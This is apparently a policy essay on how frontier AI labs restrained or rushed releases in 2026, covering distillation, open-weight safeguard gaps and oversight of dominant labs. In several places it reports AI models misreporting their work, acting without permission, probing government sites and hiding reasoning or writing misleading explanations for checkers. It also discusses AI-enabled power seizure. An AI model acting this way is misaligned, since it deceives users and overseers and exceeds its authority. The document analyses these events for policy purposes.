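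Anthropic's argument depended on its ability to judge its own models. The same risk report described an unreleased system called Model 2, which staff used heavily and which seemed stronger than Mythos 5 on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had less confidence in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of Anthropic's previous report, had found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. That review covered older models, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong in August, but it does show why outsiders might hesitate to rely on a lab's own finding that it can safely continue.

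Outsiders could not check OpenAI's reasons either. 刘 describes commenters who wondered whether labs might start using safety as an excuse when training runs had gone badly.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

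On September 28, OpenAI scrapped the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in both respects.

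This is strong evidence that a safety test can stop a release even when the top labs are closely matched. OpenAI had a product that was better on some measures, a launch date for it, and rivals that were still releasing models, including a new one from Google two days later.

OpenAI's sacrifice was still limited, because its customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a stronger model. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so customers already had something new. GPT-6 Astra was still close to the best Google and Anthropic models in late October, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

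Customers would also have disliked a model that misreported its work or acted without permission, so shelving it protected OpenAI's business as well as the public. Mythos is a better test of whether a lab will give up sales to protect strangers, because many of the potential hacking victims were not Anthropic's customers.

### Models that stay inside

A lab can still use a model it keeps from the public. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos for six weeks before the April announcement, and in August they were using Model 2 to write code and generate data, although the company had no plans to sell it. A limited release can even protect a research lead, since rivals cannot study the model or train on its answers.

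*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reports that by November both labs had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the labs could release them safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Staff also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

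The sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. If so, a lab that keeps such a model internal and uses it for research avoids some risks, such as misuse by customers, but accepts others. Anthropic's spokesperson likewise told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

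Some of the employees, who spoke anonymously, feared that executives would put profit first, and many wanted more restraint than their employers had so far shown. These are fears rather than measurements, and neither the number of sources nor their seniority shows what share of staff agreed with them, but they had direct knowledge that outsiders lack.

### Explaining the delays

The simplest explanation for the holds on Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra is that the labs found dangers in testing, since each named a particular ability or behavior that worried it. OpenAI had less certain evidence for its August pause. It had seen early signs that Astra might be dangerous and could not rule that out.

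Staff may have added to the pressure to pause. Several senior people working on safety or ethics had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios in August that more researchers would have left without a pause. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed a public letter about slowing development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. The timing is consistent with that view, but the security incidents could have prompted both the letter and the pauses.

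There is little sign that the government asked for any of the holds in the table. President Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company did so the day before a White House meeting with AI executives, so it may still have wanted to show that it could restrain itself.

Preparing to go public could push a lab toward either release or restraint. Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing, when a new product would have helped to attract investors, but a serious accident before the sale would have been a disaster for the company. Some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about AI's dangers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, while another found the warnings credible. Heath (2026), in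 *Will Anthropic slow down?*, suspects that OpenAI's August pause would have moved its share price sharply had the company already been public. Both labs were preparing to list during that summer's pauses and releases, so the prospect of a listing can't by itself explain why they sometimes waited and sometimes went ahead.

A lab's lead seems to explain how long it waited better than whether it waited. The three early delays lasted from six months to nearly two years. In 2026, when the top labs were much closer together, the longest hold on a finished model that later reached the public was nine weeks, by the lab that was probably ahead. But waiting also became more expensive over those years. Anthropic had no product to sell in 2022 and was earning billions of dollars a quarter by 2026, so even a lab with a long lead would have had more reason to hurry.

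The list is also incomplete in a way that makes the labs look good, because they like to announce restraint and have no reason to announce that they rushed. Some restraint stays hidden too. Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped building most new features, but didn't describe this fully until the end of August. The seven cases here were chosen because they became public, so they can't show how often a lab with a given lead holds back.

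None of the 2026 cases shows a lab knowingly giving up its place among the leaders for safety. Every pause was short or partial enough for the lab to stay near the front. A lab with a small lead or a good stock of other products can manage that kind of restraint. A pause long enough for rivals to overtake it would be a much harder test of its restraint.

### Whether a careful lab has to stay in front

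Anthropic has long justified developing frontier models on safety grounds. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave, calls this a calculated bet. The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than "to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". *Core Views on AI Safety* adds that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them.

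Mythos supports part of this argument. Anthropic could give defenders a head start only because it had the model before attackers had anything similar. A careful lab six months behind could not have done this, though it could have published good research.

The argument for a careful lab staying in front is weakest where it assumes that powerful AI is coming at much the same speed whatever that lab does. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab leads and 12% if a careful lab does. Staying in front then looks worthwhile, unless the careful lab's presence makes every other lab test less and move faster. That might raise the 12% to 22%, and the careful lab would have done better to stay out. Anthropic took this danger seriously in 2022, when it held Claude back, and again in June 2026, when it designed Fable 5 to give less help to people building frontier models. It feared speeding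 up developers with weaker safeguards. It first planned to restrict this help without telling users, then backed down and made the restriction visible.

Stratechery interpreted that episode as a sign that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models. The publication argues that the company is sincere, and that this is worrying because people convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything that also helps their business.

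Other critics think Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement's main charge is that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also pointed to the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause even if other labs did not. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all have the same objection.

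Anthropic could reply that if it stopped, another lab would build self-improving AI with less care. But as long as a less careful rival is close behind, that argument favors continuing no matter how dangerous the technology is, and greater danger makes it seem even more important that the careful lab gets there first. To show that the argument has a limit, a lab would have to name in advance the evidence that would make it stop even if its rivals continued. Anthropic told Mills that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but that leaves the company to decide when.

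OpenAI's August pause also counts against the idea that restraint depends on the most safety-minded lab leading the market. Anthropic had the stronger reputation for caution and the larger revenue, but OpenAI announced its pause first, while Anthropic was arguing that it didn't need one.

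## How followers copy or undo a leader's safety work

The benefit of a leader's caution depends partly on its rivals. They may adopt its safety methods, so that one company's research protects several companies' customers. Or they may match its dangerous capabilities without its safeguards, and the public then loses the protection those safeguards provided.

### Who gains from a published safety method

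A published safety method is what economists call a public good. Any number of labs can use it without using it up, and the lab that paid for it can't stop the others from using it. Suppose a new way of testing models costs $30 million to develop and would save each of five labs $10 million. Together the labs would gain a net $20 million, but a lab that developed and published it alone would lose $20 million, so each waits for another to do it. This calculation leaves out the public's gain from fewer accidents.

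*Position* (2025) traces this argument to Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work on invention. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests there may be a shortage of exploratory safety research in particular. This research needs a lot of money up front and mostly produces algorithms, which spill over to other firms more often than physical assets do.

Publishing a testing method can also shorten a leader's lead. If the method lets a lab finish the same tests a month sooner, a leader that keeps it secret gains a month on any rival that tests as carefully.

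Followers can use published safety methods to release models sooner instead of making them safer. A follower that used to spend four months on safety work might get the same protection in two and release its model two months earlier, with the same risk as before. It becomes safer if it still spends the four months, or if it would otherwise have skipped the work because it took too long.

### What rivals have adopted

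Labs have often copied one another's safety methods, most readily when the methods also improved the product. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgments about which of two results was better. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard step in building chatbots. It made models better at doing what people wanted, an improvement customers would pay for.

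In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Two years later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reported using the approach to train DeepSeek-V3, mainly to improve answers that no automatic check could grade. A follower can therefore adopt a safety method for a purpose other than safety.

Safety policies have spread as well. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. A written policy is much easier to copy than the testing and safeguards it describes.

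Moonshot went further when it deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits. Few customers are likely to have asked for that, so it is better evidence of a follower giving something up for safety. Maier cautions that outsiders could not check Moonshot's figures at the time of the announcement, because the company had not yet published the weights.

### How followers' safeguards compare

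Tests of open-weight models in 2026 found large gaps in their safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined what was probably the most capable open model at its release in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten longer tasks that asked it to develop exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. Z.ai had published no safeguard results.

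The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks.

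The difference is due partly to carelessness and partly to open weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists protections that work only while a developer controls access, such as monitoring users, banning accounts and withdrawing a model. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives these up, so it would offer less protection than Anthropic even if it copied all of Anthropic's methods. But open weights also have a safety benefit, because outsiders need them for some research, including some of AISI's own.

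CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but for the safeguard tests it used the American models as the public gets them. Z.ai may protect its hosted service better than these results suggest, but that would make no difference to someone who downloads the model.

### How long a delay protects the public

Withholding a dangerous capability protects the public only until another developer releases it without effective safeguards. Suppose a leader finishes a model that can find flaws in widely used software, and plans to delay its release for six months while it builds safeguards. A follower is working on a model with the same ability and no effective safeguards. The table shows when the public first gets access to this ability without effective safeguards, counting from the day the leader finishes its model.

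| What the leader does | Follower releases after 3 months | Follower releases after 9 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases at once, without safeguards | Immediately | Immediately |
| Waits six months, then releases without safeguards | Month 3 | Month 6 |
| Waits six months, then releases with effective safeguards | Month 3 | Month 9 |

If a leader delays a release by six months but its nearest follower is only three months behind, the last three months of the delay cost the leader sales and add little protection. The whole delay provides protection if the follower is nine months behind, and the leader's safeguards then provide three more months of it after release, before the follower catches up.

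Even a three-month delay can be valuable if defenders use it. If they repaired 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, they would fix 49% of the systems in three months, 74% in six and 87% in nine, so the earliest months help most. This works only if the leader gives defenders early access or tells them what to repair, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Vaccines and other biological defenses usually take much longer to prepare, so a short delay would help less against biological weapons.

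Like the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards, this arithmetic applies to misuse, not to a model that acts against its developers' wishes.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In its hacking tests, the gap shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by the summer of 2026. Open models can also make attacks cheaper. AISI puts the cost of a full-length attempt on its simulated company network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

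Anthropic's nine-week hold on Mythos seems to have ended well before a comparable model was available without safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar leap in hacking ability the same month, according to UK AISI, but its public version had safeguards. Kimi K3 came out more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and was still clearly weaker. In UK AISI and CAISI tests on 41 known software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average. However, Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it in earlier tests.

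### Copying abilities without the safeguards

A follower can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how distillation has spread from academic experiments to industry. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an Alibaba model.

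A copied model tends to learn whatever its examples demonstrate. If a follower collects only answers about programming and reasoning, those examples don't show the model how to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argued that models built this way are unlikely to keep the company's safeguards. A follower could still add its own safeguards, so distillation alone doesn't make a model unsafe. The tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't compare distilled models with similar undistilled ones, so they can't show how much of the weakness comes from copying.

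In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to distill its models. By Anthropic's account, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The three US agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot released Kimi K3 five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, so if the allegation is true, copying can be very fast.

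China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. A US official said the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited better engineering, algorithms and data.

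Their disagreement matters for restraint because a leader's delay also delays anyone who relies on copying it. Suppose a follower would need nine months to match a new model alone, but only three months after the leader's release if it can train on the model's answers. If the leader releases at once, a copy without safeguards appears in month 3. If the leader waits six months, the copy appears in month 9, so the public gets six more months without it. The leader's delay would not slow a follower that could match the model alone in three months.

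*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. New chip restrictions may have more effect. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If followers were slower, a leader's delays would be effective for longer.

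Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens (the units of text that models process) in paid traffic and gave up a meaningful amount of revenue. Distillers are paying customers, so a lab has a reason to tolerate them. They can also move to a less protected lab, which may undo one company's effort. Defenses against copying therefore have some of the same problem as published safety research, since one lab pays and others benefit. Anthropic still had a commercial motive, because cheap copies compete with Claude.

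### Making safety work pay

Labs can gain more from safety research by sharing results. If five labs each spend $30 million developing a method worth $10 million to every lab, and share all five methods, each lab receives $50 million in value. A lab that contributed nothing would gain even more, so the arrangement may fail unless the others can exclude it.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, share information about weaknesses in models, threats and worrying capabilities under a March 2025 agreement, according to *FMF Information Sharing*. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Rivals may find it easier to cooperate against distillation than on safety methods, because stopping distillation protects all their sales.

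Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that labs would avoid duplicate work and raise minimum standards across the industry if they exchanged safety methods directly. Felstead lists six American companies as members of the Frontier Model Forum and notes that few details of its information-sharing are public. An exchange limited to members would leave out the Chinese open-weight developers, and antitrust law may restrict how much even the members can cooperate.

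Since published research reaches everyone, labs could adopt a norm of publishing what makes models safer and holding back what makes them more powerful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats publishing safety findings and publishing capability findings as policies with different effects, but a single discovery can improve both safety and capability, as training on human feedback did. Publishing the full details of a safeguard might also help people evade it, so labs may need to share some findings only with other developers.

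Public money would let a lab or university do the research without having to recover the cost from customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that the government could instead require AI companies to buy insurance from a mutual insurer they own together. The companies would then, in effect, fund safety research jointly, and none could benefit without paying. *Position* proposes that frontier labs release small open versions of their models for outside researchers to study, which it estimates would take one extra distillation run per lab. The benefit depends on whether findings from a small model carry over to a large one, and some dangers may appear only in the large one.

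A binding standard would benefit the leader by making its rivals pay for the same precautions. If safeguards add 5% to a lab's costs, a lab that adopts them alone must charge more or earn less. If every lab must adopt them, none loses customers to a rival that skips them. The leader may even gain, because it already knows how to comply. It would then have a reason to ask for strict rules, but it would also be tempted to favor rules that only it can meet.

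A lab could also keep its best safety methods secret and profit from them, since businesses will pay more for an AI agent that stays within its instructions. Exclusive use would give the lab a reason to fund research that it would otherwise leave to others. But the public would gain much less than if every lab used the methods. Suppose five labs each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one finds a method that halves its own chance. If it keeps the method secret, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 18.5% to 16.8%. If all five use it, the chance falls to 9.6%.

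A lab that keeps a safety method secret would suffer, as would its customers, if a rival caused a catastrophe. The lab might be able to share the method to help prevent one and still keep its selling point, because customers also pay for how well a company applies a method and for its record. OpenAI helped publish a method for training AI on human feedback in 2017 and still used it to build the most successful chatbot five years later.

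## Whether a dominant developer could escape outside oversight

A lab too far ahead for rivals to catch would have time for careful testing, but outsiders would find it harder to make sure it used that time well. Some researchers fear that customers, staff, courts and governments would lose influence over such a lab. Its safety would then depend on its managers' choices.

### How a lead could become power

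*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how dominance in AI might turn into political power. Carvalho assumes that advanced AI will keep requiring huge investment and secret knowledge, so only a few companies can build it. In this scenario, governments want growth and fear foreign competition, so they give these companies special legal treatment. The companies then take over much of the rest of the economy, including energy and logistics. They also become partners of the security services, because AI matters for national security. Eventually they could pressure a whole country, or harm a firm they disliked, by cutting off its access to AI.

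Carvalho calls this outcome a tail risk and notes that the process depends on the companies' moat. If a follower can catch up cheaply, anyone the leader cuts off can go elsewhere. But a competitive market would remove only part of the political risk, because another danger in the paper does not depend on a moat. Once AI can replace most workers, elites may see little reason to keep paying for public education or to preserve democratic institutions.

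Apollo Research, a safety organization, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could keep its best models to itself, use them to speed up its own research, and gain great power before outsiders noticed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few leaders with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power. They would need fewer people to cooperate, because AI could replace staff, officials and soldiers who might have refused.

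Together, these works suggest a sequence in which a lasting lead brings a lab money and influence, the government comes to depend on it, outsiders have no similar model to check its claims against, and the lab keeps its strongest systems internal. The events of 2026 support some of these steps better than others.

Commercial success gave Anthropic little political protection. It earned more than OpenAI in the second quarter and probably had the best model, yet the Pentagon blacklisted it in March and the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June. However, Anthropic was only slightly ahead and the government had other suppliers, so its case is weak evidence of what would happen to a lab with a lead of several years.

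There is some evidence that the US government depends on AI developers' products. When the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products, it gave them up to 180 days, although it had just called those products a significant risk. Replacing a model evidently takes time even when good alternatives exist.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that outsiders know too little about models inside the labs. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September that these models often run without safeguards and before much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off when their models attacked other companies during tests that summer. Chan thinks the evaluations that labs publish before a release may not reflect how they use the model.

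All this happened while the top labs were competing closely, so dominance did not cause it. A dominant lab could make it worse by selling an older model for longer while using a much stronger one internally. But outsiders can still notice some effects of internal use, as when Hugging Face disclosed the July attack by OpenAI's agents.

### What rivals provide

Outsiders can compare a lab with its rivals. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from the nonprofit METR, covers the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. If one lab tells officials that a safeguard will take a year to build, and three others have built it in two months, the officials have good reason to doubt the first lab. If there were only one lab, they would have to rely on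 its own account or on experts who had never worked with anything similar.

Outsiders may also need another developer's model to defend themselves. Fortune reported in July that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to defend against the attack after the safeguards on American models hindered its efforts.

Rival labs give staff who disagree with their managers somewhere else to work. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning in May 2024, and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, moved there that August. Anthropic's founders had earlier left OpenAI. If one lab dominated, a researcher who resigned in protest might have to give up frontier research. Managers would then have less reason to worry about resignations, especially if AI was doing much of the work.

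Alternative suppliers make it easier for customers to leave and for governments to act. Suppose officials find a flaw in a widely used model. Repairs will take 19 days, and the officials expect the flaw to cause $5 billion of damage in that time if the model stays in use. If customers can switch to a similar model, a shutdown costs the economy $50 million a day, or about $1 billion in total, and is clearly worthwhile. If no other model can do the work, a shutdown might cost $1 billion a day, or $19 billion in total, and the officials would probably leave the model running.

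Rivals are a weaker check on practices they all share. A researcher who objects to running internal models without safeguards gains little by moving to another lab that does the same, and comparing the labs won't reveal a danger that all of them have missed.

### The June order to Anthropic

The main reply to the argument is that governments have powerful tools. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence, but it still complied and withdrew a product it had supplied to hundreds of millions of people.

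The government used export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted some internal use. But it did not bar American employees from using the models, so a lab with enough American staff could have continued most of its internal research.

The government also gained some influence over later models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose them if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

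This is clear evidence that a leading lab could not escape state control in 2026, but it is less reassuring about how well the state used that control. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. It also reports that the order apparently followed a warning from Amazon, which owns shares in Anthropic and develops competing models. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

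The rival labs' products helped outsiders judge the dispute. Anyone with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the details of the software flaws could test Anthropic's claim that other public models also found them. If Anthropic had been the only company with such a model, the public would have had to decide whether to believe the company or the government.

State control can also escape public oversight. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order to Anthropic made a supposedly voluntary scheme for reviewing new models mandatory. The think tank accepts that another administration might have acted similarly for good reasons. But it warns that a president could secretly approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, perhaps because his family had invested in the first. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many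 Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the government had not published the scheme, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off the models a "kill switch". If the leading lab is American and nobody else has a comparable model, a European government depends on decisions by both the lab and the US government and has little control over either.

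### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

A government can also use its power to remove a lab's own safety limits. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), drawing on a court opinion, reports that on February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.

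OpenAI signed a contract for classified work with the department a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. An alternative supplier would protect the government from a reckless lab, but here it also made it easier for the government to punish a lab for setting limits. A lab with no rivals could have insisted more firmly on its limits, or on terms that served only itself.

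The Pentagon also had a serious argument about control. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that relies on one company's model cannot easily accept new restrictions during a war, and many people would rather have an elected government set such rules than a private company. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government could stop buying Claude if it did not trust it. The supply chain label went further, because it also stopped defense contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. They could still use it elsewhere, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

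Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and the courts disagreed. In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation she reviewed was unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin found the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. That interest also suggests that officials found Claude useful enough to want it despite the dispute.

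On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling also remained in effect.

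On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

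Anthropic kept its limits but lost its Pentagon business. It could absorb the loss because most of its revenue came from other customers. A lab that depended on one large government contract would have found it much harder to refuse. A strong market position can thus help a lab maintain restraint under pressure from the state as well as from competitors, although it would equally help a lab stick to bad decisions.

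### Whether one lab is easier to supervise

Some forms of oversight would probably work better with a monopoly than with a crowded market. A regulator with 60 qualified inspectors could send all of them to a single lab, but only 12 to each of five. With a single lab, it would also have only one set of data centers to monitor and one group of managers to hold responsible. Those managers could not object that a delay would let a domestic competitor overtake them.

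Governments have also restrained powerful companies before. Carvalho notes that states nationalized or took control of factories during major wars, and the US government eventually broke up AT&T. But a government that depends on a company can protect it. The Defense Department relied on AT&T's military research and pressed for the 1956 settlement that kept the company whole. The later lawsuit that broke it up took ten years, and a lab that used AI to speed up its own research could change a great deal in that time.

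Extra inspectors help only if they can understand what they see. At a dominant lab, the best experts on its models would work for the lab, and the best tools for examining those models might be the models themselves. One lab would be easier to watch than five, but officials would have more trouble judging its claims, and shutting it down would do the country more harm. Whether it would be easier to oversee overall depends on how far ahead it is. Officials can still use a follower's models for comparison and as a replacement if the follower is six months behind, but not if the nearest one is five years behind.

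### Who controls Anthropic

If outside pressure weakened, a lab's internal rules would matter more. Anthropic has the most elaborate rules of the leading labs. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Employees other than the founders can vote only on a limited set of questions.

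Public shareholders have almost no control. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they can hold at most 49.9% of the vote and, according to the filing, generally cannot change the outcome of any vote. Their votes matter mainly when the founders disagree, because the votes from the founders' share are then split the same way as the public's. That share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days.

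The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' votes were meant to insulate them from shareholder pressure. This could protect a long delay or an expensive safety program from investors who want faster growth, but it would equally protect the founders from investors who thought they were being reckless.

The trust is the main check on the founders, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. In October, its four members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty.

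The trust had also not used all its power before the company went public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a board with seven seats in early October. The trust could fill four of them, a majority, but one of those four was vacant, so the trust and shareholders had each chosen three directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie.

The trust would keep its legal rights even if Anthropic no longer needed customers' or investors' goodwill, since the trustees' power comes from the company's charter. But the trust is not outside oversight in the usual sense, because its trustees choose their successors and, as loops notes, the agreement governing it is not public. If the trustees became too close to the managers, the public could not replace them.

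Shareholders would lose influence sooner. An investor who objects to Anthropic's conduct can sell the shares, and if many do so, the price falls. A lower price matters to the company while it pays staff in shares and may need to raise more money. A monopoly that could pay for everything from its profits would have much less reason to care about its share price.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave outside evaluators a regular place inside the company, as announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026). The table shows what each evaluator can see and how much the lab controls what the evaluator publishes.

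| Evaluator | Access | The lab's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
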